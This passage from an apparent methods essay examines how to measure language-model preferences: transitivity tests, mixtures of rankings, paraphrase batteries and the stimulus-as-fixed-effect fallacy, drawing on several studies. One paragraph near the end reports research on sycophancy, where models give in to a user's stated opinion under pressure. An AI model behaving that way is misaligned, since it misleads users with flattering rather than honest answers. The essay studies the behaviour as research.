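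The *CAPE* study comes closer to a measurement. Sandhan and colleagues gave the questionnaire in two settings, with each item on its own or with all the previous items and answers left in the prompt. Each item describes a habit, such as worrying about things, and the model rates how well it applies on a five-point scale from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The researchers ran each setting three times and varied something between runs, such as the order of the answer options. The table gives some of the results as the percentage of items on which all three runs agreed.

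| Model | What varied between runs | Items asked separately | Earlier answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Order of the answer options | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instructions | 13% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Temperature | 41% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Paraphrase of the items | 72% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Wording of the answer options | 62% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Temperature | 40% | 24% |

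Agreement usually rose when the earlier answers stayed in the prompt, but it sometimes fell sharply. The answers also changed, especially for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, whose personality scores were very different in the two settings. Keeping the earlier answers therefore did more than reduce noise.

In the most relevant experiment, models at first chose the middle option, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 items. Sandhan and colleagues then rewrote every earlier answer in the prompt as the middle option. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo now chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. These are old models, and the rewritten answers were to other items, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would copy its earlier answer when asked the same question again. But if answers to different questions can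 have this much influence, a researcher can't assume that two answers to the same question are independent.

One way to measure the copying would be to falsify the first answer to a repeated question. The disposition could still change during the conversation, however. For people, *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) replaces the fixed preference with one that drifts gradually, which makes nearby answers resemble each other more than distant ones. In a conversation with a language model, such drift would be hard to distinguish from the influence of earlier answers.

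### What three options reveal together

A researcher who can't separate error from mixture with one pair may do better with several, because a single ranking limits how the choice probabilities of different pairs can fit together. *Stochastic transitivity* is the name for such limits. Suppose the model picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time. *Weak* stochastic transitivity requires it to pick x over z at least half the time too. *Strong* stochastic transitivity requires it to pick x over z at least as often as in the more lopsided of the other two pairs:

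$$P(x \succ z) \ge \max\big(P(x \succ y),\, P(y \succ z)\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, because two score gaps in the same direction add up to a gap at least as large as either of them. For example, if x scores 1 more than y and y scores 2 more than z, the probability of choosing x over y is 0.73 and that of choosing y over z is 0.88. The gap between x and z is 3, so the probability of choosing x over z is 0.95.

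A mixture of rankings can violate strong transitivity even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model ranks the bug over the poem and the poem over a recipe in 60% of calls, and the recipe over the bug and the bug over the poem in the other 40%. The bug beats the poem in every call, and the poem beats the recipe in 60% of calls. Strong transitivity then requires the bug to beat the recipe in every call, but it does so in only 60%.

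With three rankings, even the weak condition can fail. If a third of calls follow the order x, y, z, a third follow y, z, x and a third follow z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each two-thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) finds a similar cycle in people's choices among Fruit Snacks, M&M's and Reese's. Difficulty comparing the snacks can't fully explain a failure of the weak condition. As one alternative, the paper suggests a mixture of people with different rankings, as in Condorcet's example, who each pick the snack they prefer 87% of the time.

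### Seven models and four ranking tasks

Chawla and colleagues think something similar happens inside individual language models. A model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and later from the feedback of many annotators. The researchers therefore suggest that it may behave like a "parliament of thoughts", in which different calls express different but coherent points of view.

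They tested seven open-weight models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B, on four tasks with 50 items each:

- *Jokes*: which of two jokes is funnier?
- *Moral Machine*: which of two people should a self-driving car sacrifice?
- *Population*: which of two US cities has more inhabitants?
- *Half-lives*: which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life?

The last two tasks have correct answers, so each has a correct ranking. Each task has 1,225 pairs. Chawla and colleagues gave every pair to every model repeatedly, in both orders and under four prompts, and labelled the options with random letters. The four prompts used two wordings of the question, each with and without a role. For jokes, the role was an experienced comedian.

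They first checked strong stochastic transitivity. For each set of three items, they calculated how far the probability for the outer pair fell short of what the condition requires, counting it as zero if there was no shortfall, and averaged over all such sets. Sampling noise alone produces some shortfalls, so they estimated how large the average would be if the condition held. They gave each item a score equal to its average win rate against the other 49 and fitted a curve that turned the gap between two scores into a win probability, requiring only that larger gaps never gave smaller probabilities. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the fitted curve.

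The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. To check that this didn't come from pooling different prompts, Chawla and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The excess appeared in all eight combinations for all 28 model-task pairs, but its size varied greatly. The median excess was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is negligible even if statistically significant, and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

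### The mixture model and its components

To explain the excess, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. In each trial the model first draws a *component* $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Each component has its own score $\theta$ for every item and its own probability $\alpha_k$ of ignoring the scores and tossing a fair coin. The overall probability of choosing item i over item j is

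$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

They summarise each fit with an *effective* number of components, which accounts for how evenly the weight is spread. Two components with equal weights count as 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
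| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure converged poorly.

Some components have a plausible interpretation. In human answers to the Moral Machine, pooled from many people, the largest component (59%) favors children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favors doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. Gemma 4 31B has a single component that resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B has components that match neither.

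On the factual tasks, Chawla and colleagues attribute the components to confusion about particular items. Denver, for example, is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it 3rd among the 50 cities in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its largest component, so the "parliament" here presumably reflects only uncertainty about Denver's size. Sets of three that include Denver violate strong transitivity more than twice as often as the average set.

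The component counts don't match the transitivity results very well. Nine of the 28 fits have about one component, and a single Bradley-Terry ranking with some coin tosses can't violate strong transitivity. Yet all 28 pairings show violations beyond sampling noise. OLMo 3 7B has only one component on half-lives, but its excess of violations there is the fifth largest in the study. The procedure may have missed some components. When Chawla and colleagues tested it on data simulated from known mixtures, it failed to recover the mixtures if most of the simulated choices were coin tosses. But some of the violations may have causes other than mixtures.

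### How a single ranking can violate strong transitivity

A random utility model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity if it gives each item a score plus noise that has the same distribution for every item. Chawla and colleagues define random utility models this way and write that all of them satisfy the condition, naming Thurstone's as an example. The condition can fail in the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model gives each option its own standard deviation.

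Suppose the model's utilities for options x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0. The standard deviation is 3 for x but only 0.3 for y and z.

| Comparison | Difference in means | Combined standard deviation | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 1 | 3.01 | 0.63 |
| y over z | 1 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| x over z | 2 | 3.01 | 0.75 |

Strong transitivity requires x to beat z at least 99% of the time, but x wins only 75% of the time. This violation arises even though there is only one ranking by mean utility, because the model compares y and z almost without noise, while every comparison with x is noisy.

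The Denver result looks a lot like this. If DeepSeek-R1 14B's evaluations of most cities are stable but its evaluations of Denver vary widely, a single set of means with a large standard deviation for Denver might account for many of the violations. The transitivity test therefore counts against the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstonian models with equal variances. It doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, even though Chawla and colleagues cite that model as a target.

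Noise that two options share can have a similar effect. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such noise from a mixture without explicitly modelling the correlation. Suppose the means are still 2, 1 and 0 and every standard deviation is 1, but the utilities of y and z have a correlation of 0.95, as might happen with two descriptions of a child in the Moral Machine. Then y beats z 99.9% of the time, because the shared fluctuations cancel out, while x beats z only 92% of the time.

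Weak transitivity would be a better test of the Thurstonian family. If the utilities are normally distributed, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the standard deviations and correlations, so a genuine cycle of majority preferences rules out every model in the family. Chawla and colleagues give one example, in which GPT-OSS 20B sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But 50 items make 19,600 sets of three, so a single example can't show how common such cycles are. Mazeika and colleagues, who used different options, found that they were rare in the largest models.

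### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

A test on held-out pairs also supports the mixture. With five components, the mixture has 245 free scores, compared with 49 for a single ranking, so it would fit the data better even if the extra components were meaningless. To guard against this, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs at random into five groups. They fitted the models to four groups, predicted the choice probabilities in the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been held out once. They compared the mixture with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and with a single ranking that allows coin tosses.

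The mixture predicted the omitted pairs at least as well as both rivals in most cases. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine and small or absent on jokes and populations. Five of the seven models have an effective count of at least 1.6 components on jokes, and four have more than 2 on populations, but in those cases the extra components did little to improve prediction. These counts seem to conflict with Chawla and colleagues' explanation that the mixture had little advantage on jokes and populations because the fits were close to a single component.

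Where the mixture predicted better, the data must contain structure that a single Bradley-Terry ranking misses. That structure could still be unequal variances or correlated noise, since all three models compared belong to the Bradley-Terry family. A Thurstonian model with a separate standard deviation for each item would be a fairer comparison, and it would need only about 50 more parameters than a single ranking. Simulating answers from such a model and counting the components the mixture procedure reports would also help. Chawla and colleagues tested the procedure only on data simulated from mixtures. It worked well with few components and worse with five, so counts like 4.89 warrant caution.

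They also acknowledge that they have no evidence for the components beyond the choice data. They propose looking for matching themes in the reasoning that some models write before answering, or for matching patterns in the models' internal activity. Either would be more informative than further calls. If a reasoning model favors children in some calls and lawful pedestrians in others, and the reasons it writes predict its choices on several different pairs, the components would be much more than a convenient way to summarize the choice data.

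### A direct test of mixtures

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) use "random utility" in a broader sense in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They allow the options' utilities to have any joint distribution, provided that no two are ever equal. Each draw of the utilities ranks the options, so any such model is a mixture of rankings.

This makes the contrast between one noisy ranking and several mixed ones less sharp. In the example with means of 2, 1 and 0, the erratic option x comes first in about 63% of draws, between y and z in about 12%, and last in about 25%. A mixture of three fixed rankings with those weights would give almost the same choice probabilities. The two accounts differ over whether the model has a few distinct, stable sets of preferences or a single set in which the preferences for some options are unsteady.

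The broader definition still has testable consequences. Whenever a draw places x above y and y above z, it must also place x above z. If the first two events have probabilities $P(x \succ y)$ and $P(y \succ z)$, they have to coincide in at least $P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - 1$ of all draws. This gives the *triangle inequality*:

$$P(x \succ z) \ge P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - 1$$

Weak transitivity and the triangle inequality don't imply each other. If x always beats y, y always beats z, and x beats z half the time, the probabilities satisfy weak transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. No mixture of rankings could produce them, because x would have to beat z every time. If x beats y and y beats z with probability 0.6 each, and x beats z with probability 0.4, the probabilities violate weak transitivity but could come from a mixture of rankings.

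Wasson and colleagues applied both kinds of test to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model chose which of two short descriptions of wrongdoing was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from each model, so the measurements had no sampling noise.

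A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets in the weak sense that the model followed it at least half the time in every pair. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 sets. A set fails if even one group of three principles within it fails, so some failures may be minor. Even so, the result casts doubt on the view that mixtures generally explain the inconsistencies. The models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues note that reasoning might change the structure of their choices.

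*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), an earlier study of several Llama models, also had mixed results. It tested whether a mixture of rankings or weak transitivity made the observed answers more probable. The mixture did for most of the models, but there were also more cases with substantial evidence against it.

Even a good fit to a mixture wouldn't prove that the underlying rankings are consistent. Suppose a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x in half of its calls, and the reverse in the other half. Every choice probability is then 0.5, which a mixture of consistent rankings could also produce. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argues on such grounds that neither weak transitivity nor the triangle inequality is a proper way to compare transitive with intransitive models when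 preferences may be mixed. For people, he recommends looking at the whole pattern of a person's answers within a block. Independent calls to a language model that each contain one choice don't produce such patterns.

Pooling makes this problem worse. When Wasson and colleagues pooled the 12 sets by averaging each model's probabilities, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture test. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test after averaging, although it had failed in each of the 12 sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, averaging produced a ranking of the principles that matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

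Chawla and colleagues tested transitivity separately for each prompt and order, but they fitted the mixture to counts pooled over all eight combinations. Suppose a model ranks jokes one way when the prompt casts it as a comedian and another way when it doesn't. The pooled counts would then contain two rankings, and the fit could report two components that the model seems to draw at random, even though the prompt determines which ranking it uses. Fitting the mixture to each prompt separately would distinguish this case from random switching between rankings.

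## Paraphrase batteries

Two prompts that place a choice in different contexts nearly always differ in wording too, so a researcher who compares only those two can't tell whether the context or the wording changed the model's choice. In a paraphrase battery, she writes several wordings for each context and uses how much the model's choices vary within each context to estimate the effect of wording.

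### Building the battery

For the bug and the poem, the design has four steps.

1. The researcher writes several prompts for each context, for example five for the programming session and five for the birthday cards. Within a context, the prompts vary in vocabulary, grammar and sentence order but describe the same situation and the same two options.
2. People who haven't seen the model's answers check that the wordings of each context mean the same. The researcher rewrites or drops any that don't.
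3. She sends every prompt many times in independent calls, with each option first in half of them.
4. She divides the variation in the answers into differences between contexts, differences between wordings of one context, and sampling noise.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's (2026) study of moral verdicts, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, provides an example of the second step. They altered thousands of stories about personal disputes, and two reviewers audited 100 of the altered versions with five yes-or-no checks. The checks covered whether the central conflict was intact, whether anything had changed by accident, and whether the text still read naturally. Both reviewers found the conflict intact in all 100, and 94% passed every check.

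Suppose the researcher runs each of her ten prompts 100 times and gets these (invented) probabilities of choosing the bug. Prompts in the same row share only their number.

| Wording | Context A: programming session | Context B: birthday cards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The model clearly favours the bug more in the programming session. But if the researcher had written only the fourth prompt for context A and the third for context B, she would have compared 0.55 with 0.72 and concluded the opposite. With 100 calls per prompt, that gap is 2.5 times its standard error. With 1,000 it would be about eight times, so a bigger experiment would have made her more confident of the wrong answer. Only one of the 25 possible pairings reverses the result, but four others shrink the gap from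 0.34 to 0.10 or less.

### The nested model

The usual way to describe such data is a model with one term for each source of variation:

$$y_{cwr} = \mu + \alpha_c + \beta_{w(c)} + \varepsilon_{cwr}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model picks the bug on call $r$ of wording $w$ in context $c$, and 0 if it picks the poem. The overall average is $\mu$, the context shifts it by $\alpha_c$, and the wording shifts it further by $\beta_{w(c)}$. The subscript $w(c)$ indicates that each wording belongs to a single context, which is why statisticians call the wordings *nested*. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the difference between a single answer and the choice probability for its prompt. If the three sources vary independently, their variances add up:

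$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma^2_{\text{context}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}$$

In the example, the five probabilities in each context have an average variance of about 0.022. Sampling noise in estimates from 100 calls accounts for about 0.002 of this, which leaves 0.020 for wording, or a standard deviation of 0.14. The two context means have a variance of 0.058. Wording and sampling account for about 0.004 of that, which leaves 0.053 for context, or a standard deviation of 0.23. The estimate for context is very rough because it comes from only two contexts. The gap between these two contexts is better established, at 3.6 times its standard error.

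Since a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, a better version of the model adds up the effects on the scale of log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_{cw}}{1-p_{cw}} = \mu + \alpha_c + \beta_{w(c)}$$

In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, Baayen recommends logistic models of this type for data with two possible answers. The left-hand side is also the difference between the two options' scores in the Bradley-Terry model, so a wording effect is a shift in the bug's score relative to the poem's.

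### Clark's fallacy

Psychologists who study language faced this problem long before language models. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and she tests many readers on the same 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If those nouns happen to be easy, testing more readers will only confirm that those 20 nouns are easy. Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973, though E. B. Coleman had raised the problem in 1964, as R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out. A researcher commits the fallacy when she treats her test items as the only ones of interest but draws a conclusion about language in general. To avoid it, she has to treat items as a *random factor*, which *Intuitive Logic Revisited* defines as one whose levels are sampled from a larger population.

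For a preference test, the population is all the ways someone might reasonably describe the context and the choice. With $W$ wordings per context and $n$ calls per wording, the standard error of the gap between two contexts is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{Wn}\right)}$$

More calls reduce only the second term. With the variances from the example and a sampling variance of 0.198 for a single answer, the precision from 100 calls per context depends heavily on how the researcher divides them.

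| Wordings per context | Calls per wording | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.07 |

With one wording, even unlimited calls would only reduce the standard error to 0.20. The last row is the most precise, but a single call per wording can't separate wording effects from sampling noise, so a researcher who wants to measure both needs to repeat some wordings. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a brain-imaging paper, makes a similar case for using more stimuli. It observes that few researchers would compare five highly variable people with five others, yet many make the same kind of comparison with stimuli.

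Suppose the context has no effect and the researcher uses one wording per context, with 100 calls for each. A standard test at the 5% level that allows only for sampling noise would then falsely report a context effect 56% of the time. This agrees with simulations of language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976), where false-alarm rates could reach at least ten times the intended level in extreme cases.

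Sometimes the researcher can use the same five phrasings of the two options in both contexts, change only the description of the session, and compare each phrasing with itself across contexts. Raaijmakers and colleagues later argued that careful matching of items greatly reduces the bias Clark described (summarised in slides by Schuurman, 2011). The description of the session would still need several wordings, because no phrase in the birthday-card description matches "programming".

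### The robustness battery in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their fitted utilities survive superficial changes to the prompt. They ran the battery on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with five kinds of change:

- *Languages*: English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- *Syntax*: altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and typing errors.
- *Framing*: "Which option do you prefer?" or "Which of these choices would you select?", for example.
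- *Labels*: A and B, Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, 1 and 2, and other pairs.
- *Software logs*: the same question after a long programming task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

The first four variations mostly keep the meaning. The fifth adds a context, so it belongs with comparisons between contexts, even though Mazeika and colleagues list it as superficial.

They fitted a mean utility to each option under every version, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the utilities for each pair of versions. They report high correlations for all five kinds of change. For comparison, they generated random utilities, which would correlate with the real ones at about zero. Beating this baseline is very easy, and shows only that two wordings don't produce unrelated rankings. To find out whether wording matters, a researcher needs the correlation between two fits to the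 *same* wording. If that were 0.99 and the correlation between wordings were 0.93, wording would matter.

### What a high correlation can hide

The outcomes in this battery range from receiving $10 to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Those two will come out in the same order under almost any wording, and a list full of such easy comparisons produces a high correlation even if closer comparisons are unstable. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each wording shifts every utility by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The utilities from two wordings would then correlate at 0.96. But for two outcomes whose underlying utilities differ by 0.2, the two wordings would give opposite rankings 36% of the time.

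A large change in a few outcomes is also easy to miss. If a translation raised 10 of 500 outcomes by one standard deviation and left the others alone, the correlation would still be about 0.99. If those 10 were all the outcomes about rights for AI systems, that correlation would mislead someone studying what models prefer about AI rights.

The Pearson correlation also ignores changes of scale. If a rewording halved every difference in score, the correlation would be 1, but a Bradley-Terry choice probability of 0.88 would fall to 0.73. Mazeika and colleagues correlated only the means, so their figures don't show whether a rewording changes the standard deviations in the Thurstonian model.

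A better report would include the size of the shifts. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores how novel models' answers are, does this for a prompt that asks for a creature from an alien planet. It reports the mean absolute difference in the models' average scores, as well as their rank correlation, for each of the 15 pairs of wordings (a baseline and five rewordings). The mean differences range from 0.49 to 2.38 points, with a median of 1.21. Each model wrote only ten answers per wording, so sampling noise may explain some of the disagreement. The equivalent for a preference test would be the change in choice probability for every pair of options that matters to the conclusion.

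### Format changes and whether they keep the meaning

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They studied "cultural alignment", or how closely a model's answers resemble the views common in a particular culture. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature zero and averaged three runs.

In Khan and colleagues' first experiment, language models answered 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered, such as "How important is religion in your life?" The researchers reversed the order of the four answers, so that 1 stood for "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". Separately, they asked for the full text of the answer instead of its number. Neither change alters the meaning of the question. With answers placed on a scale from 0 to 1, the effects of these changes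 were often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

The second experiment used cover letters for technology jobs. GPT-4o rewrote each letter in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then rated the rewritten letters, and Khan and colleagues changed four features of the rating task.

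| Change | Effect sizes across the six dimensions | Dimensions with p < 0.01 | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 | No, the question is different |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.031 to 0.088 | 4 | Partly, the possible answers differ |
| Role: hiring manager, career coach or job applicant | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 | No, the context is different |
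| Giving reasons or only a rating | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 | Yes, but the procedure differs |

Khan and colleagues call all of these changes "non-semantic", which seems too strong. Their hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", while the other two roles include nothing similar. Such a manager might reasonably favour letters with a long-term outlook, and the role had its largest effect on that dimension.

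A subtler problem is that the same answer gets different scores on scales of different lengths. "Very likely" is the top answer on the four-point and five-point scales but ranks second to "Extremely likely" on the six-point scale, so after conversion to a 0-to-1 scale it counts as 1, 1 and 0.8. A model that always answered "Very likely" would therefore show a scale-length effect of 0.09 by the study's formula, slightly more than the largest effect in that row.

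The formula for changes with two versions is odd too. Khan and colleagues multiply each version's average rating by its share of the answers before subtracting one from the other:

$$\left|w_1\mu_1 - w_2\mu_2\right|$$

If each version has half the answers, this formula gives half the difference between the averages, so an effect of 0.114 in the survey experiment means a shift of 0.228. If the shares are unequal, the formula gives a positive effect even when the averages are identical. With equal shares and ratings between 0 and 1, the effect can't exceed 0.5, so the 0.770 for giving reasons must involve a wider scale or unequal shares, and it isn't comparable with the benchmark of 0.114.

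The survey experiment is therefore better evidence of instability, since both of its changes leave the question unchanged. However, it concerns the layout of the answers more than the phrasing of the question, and the reversal is a kind of position effect. Using temperature zero may also have exaggerated the shifts.

### Rewordings compared with reruns

*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* provides the comparison that Mazeika and colleagues' random baseline doesn't. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), who work at a company called Unusual, asked OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search to recommend brands. They measured the overlap between two lists of recommendations with the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share three brands have a similarity of 3/7, or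 0.43.

The study first ran 50 prompts 30 times each and found that two answers to the same prompt had an average similarity between 0.50 and 0.61, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. It then reworded about 20 other requests. "Cosmetic" rewordings, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (software for managing customers), gave an average similarity of 0.288, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.215 to 0.361. For lists of equal length, answers to the same prompt therefore share roughly 67% to 76% of their brands, while answers to two rewordings share only 45%. Answers from two different companies' models to the same prompt were slightly more similar than answers to two rewordings, at 0.33. More reasoning before the answer made little difference.

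Other rewordings added a constraint, for example by asking for a CRM for a start-up with fewer than 50 people. The similarity fell to 0.135, but these are different requests, so the brands should ideally differ.

The cosmetic result is strong evidence that small changes in wording can matter far more than sampling noise. It may not carry over to choices between two described options, because a slightly different search query can bring up different web pages, and the model then chooses from different brands. The baseline also came from a separate set of prompts. A baseline from the same prompts would have been more convincing, and Jack and colleagues could have calculated one because they ran each reworded prompt 20 times.

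van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a task closer to a preference test. They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong, and had four models pick a verdict from a fixed list. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the first or third person without the forum's special vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original, next to the percentage of stories on which those three runs disagreed.

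| Model | Three runs disagreed | Surface edits | Point-of-view edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effects of the surface edits were largely within the noise. But the first column isn't a fair baseline for the other two, because three runs have three chances to disagree, while each edited story had only one chance to differ from the usual verdict. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a fourth run of the original would differ from the majority of the first three only a third to two-thirds as often as those three disagree among themselves. For GPT-4.1, that gives a baseline between 1.3% and 2.6%, well below the 7.3% for surface edits. For DeepSeek V3, it gives 4.5% to 8.9%, so sampling noise could account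 for nearly all of its changes. The surface edits probably had a small effect on some of the models.

The point-of-view edits have larger effects than any plausible baseline. They also change much more of the text than a surface edit does, which makes the two hard to compare. *Compared to What?* (2026) deals with this by having a model write paraphrases that change about the same fraction of the text as the edit under study. A researcher could then test whether the narrator's point of view matters or any extensive rewrite would have similar effects. Changing the point of view may also change the question the model is answering, since a model that no longer recognises the forum may stop applying its standards.

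The largest effects came from changes to the instructions. In a smaller test on 100 unedited stories, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to give an explanation before the verdict, and 22.5% changed when the same instructions moved to the *system prompt*, a separate message that sets up the conversation. But this sample had equal numbers of stories for each of four verdicts, while in the full set more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person. That verdict was the most stable, so the balanced sample had more stories whose verdicts change easily. Part of the difference between the effects of instruction changes and content edits therefore comes from the choice of stories.

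### Broken answers and near ties

A paraphrase can also break the format of an answer without changing the choice. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result in a strict machine-readable format. They ran a base prompt and three paraphrases three times each, using the repeated base prompt as their noise baseline. Llama 3 8B produced readable output in 95% of cases with the base prompt but only 15% with one of the paraphrases. Where a category was still recognisable, it usually matched the original, often in more than 90% of cases. A researcher who discards unreadable answers, or counts them as changed choices, could therefore mistake a formatting failure for an effect of wording on the choice, and should report the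 two separately.

The number of reversed choices is also misleading when some choices are much closer than others. Suppose a rewording lowers the bug's score by 0.5 in the Bradley-Terry model. A choice probability of 0.55 then falls to 0.43, which reverses the majority choice. The same effect lowers a probability of 0.95 only to 0.92, so the majority choice stays the same. Similarly, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts that varied more between identical runs also changed more often after an edit. They measured the variation in runs 2 to 15 and the changes against run 1, so the same random answers couldn't inflate both.

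Research on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give in to the user's opinion, faces the same problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) groups questions by how strongly the model originally favored its answer over the rival, then compares different kinds of pressure only within each group. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that the effects of pressure were several times larger when a model was close to undecided, although questions on which the model was certain still made up about half of those most affected. Researchers using a paraphrase battery can similarly report shifts in log-odds along with reversals.

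### Companion items

If a preference holds across every wording in a battery, that is good evidence that no single phrase produced it, but not that the model weighed the options. A model that always picks whichever option mentions software would pass, and so would a model that refuses every question. A model that picks between two options at random would also pass, because its choice probability is 0.5 under every wording.

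Detecting such cases requires *companion items*, prompts that stay close to the original but change a fact that should change the answer. The researcher might add that someone has already fixed the bug, or that the poem is for a wedding in ten minutes and the bug can wait a week. A model that follows the content should then choose the poem much more often. A model that chooses software out of habit would choose it just as often as before, and its perfect score on the paraphrases would be very weak evidence that it follows the content.

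Mazeika and colleagues also told the model that it was a particular politician, for instance with "You are Joe Biden", and fitted utilities to its choices again. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The method can therefore detect a change in preferences when one should occur, which makes the high correlations across wordings more informative. However, a high correlation doesn't establish that two sets of preferences are the same, because the utilities of two different people with similar politics can correlate as highly as those from two wordings of one question.

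The right answer to a companion item has to be clear. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added sentences such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone rose by 4.3 percentage points. They acknowledge that the rise could be a sensible response to new evidence or undue deference to other people's opinions. When they added "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the share rose by 1.9 points, which is no easier to interpret. The right answer is much less open to dispute when the added sentence is a fact like "someone has already fixed the bug".

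### Reading a failure

When one wording gives a very different result from the others, the researcher should first suspect that its meaning is different. In the example, the third wording for the birthday cards gave 0.72, while the other four gave between 0.28 and 0.35. Perhaps only the third described the bug as quick to fix. Even a strict paraphrase can convey extra information, as the ground-beef labels do.

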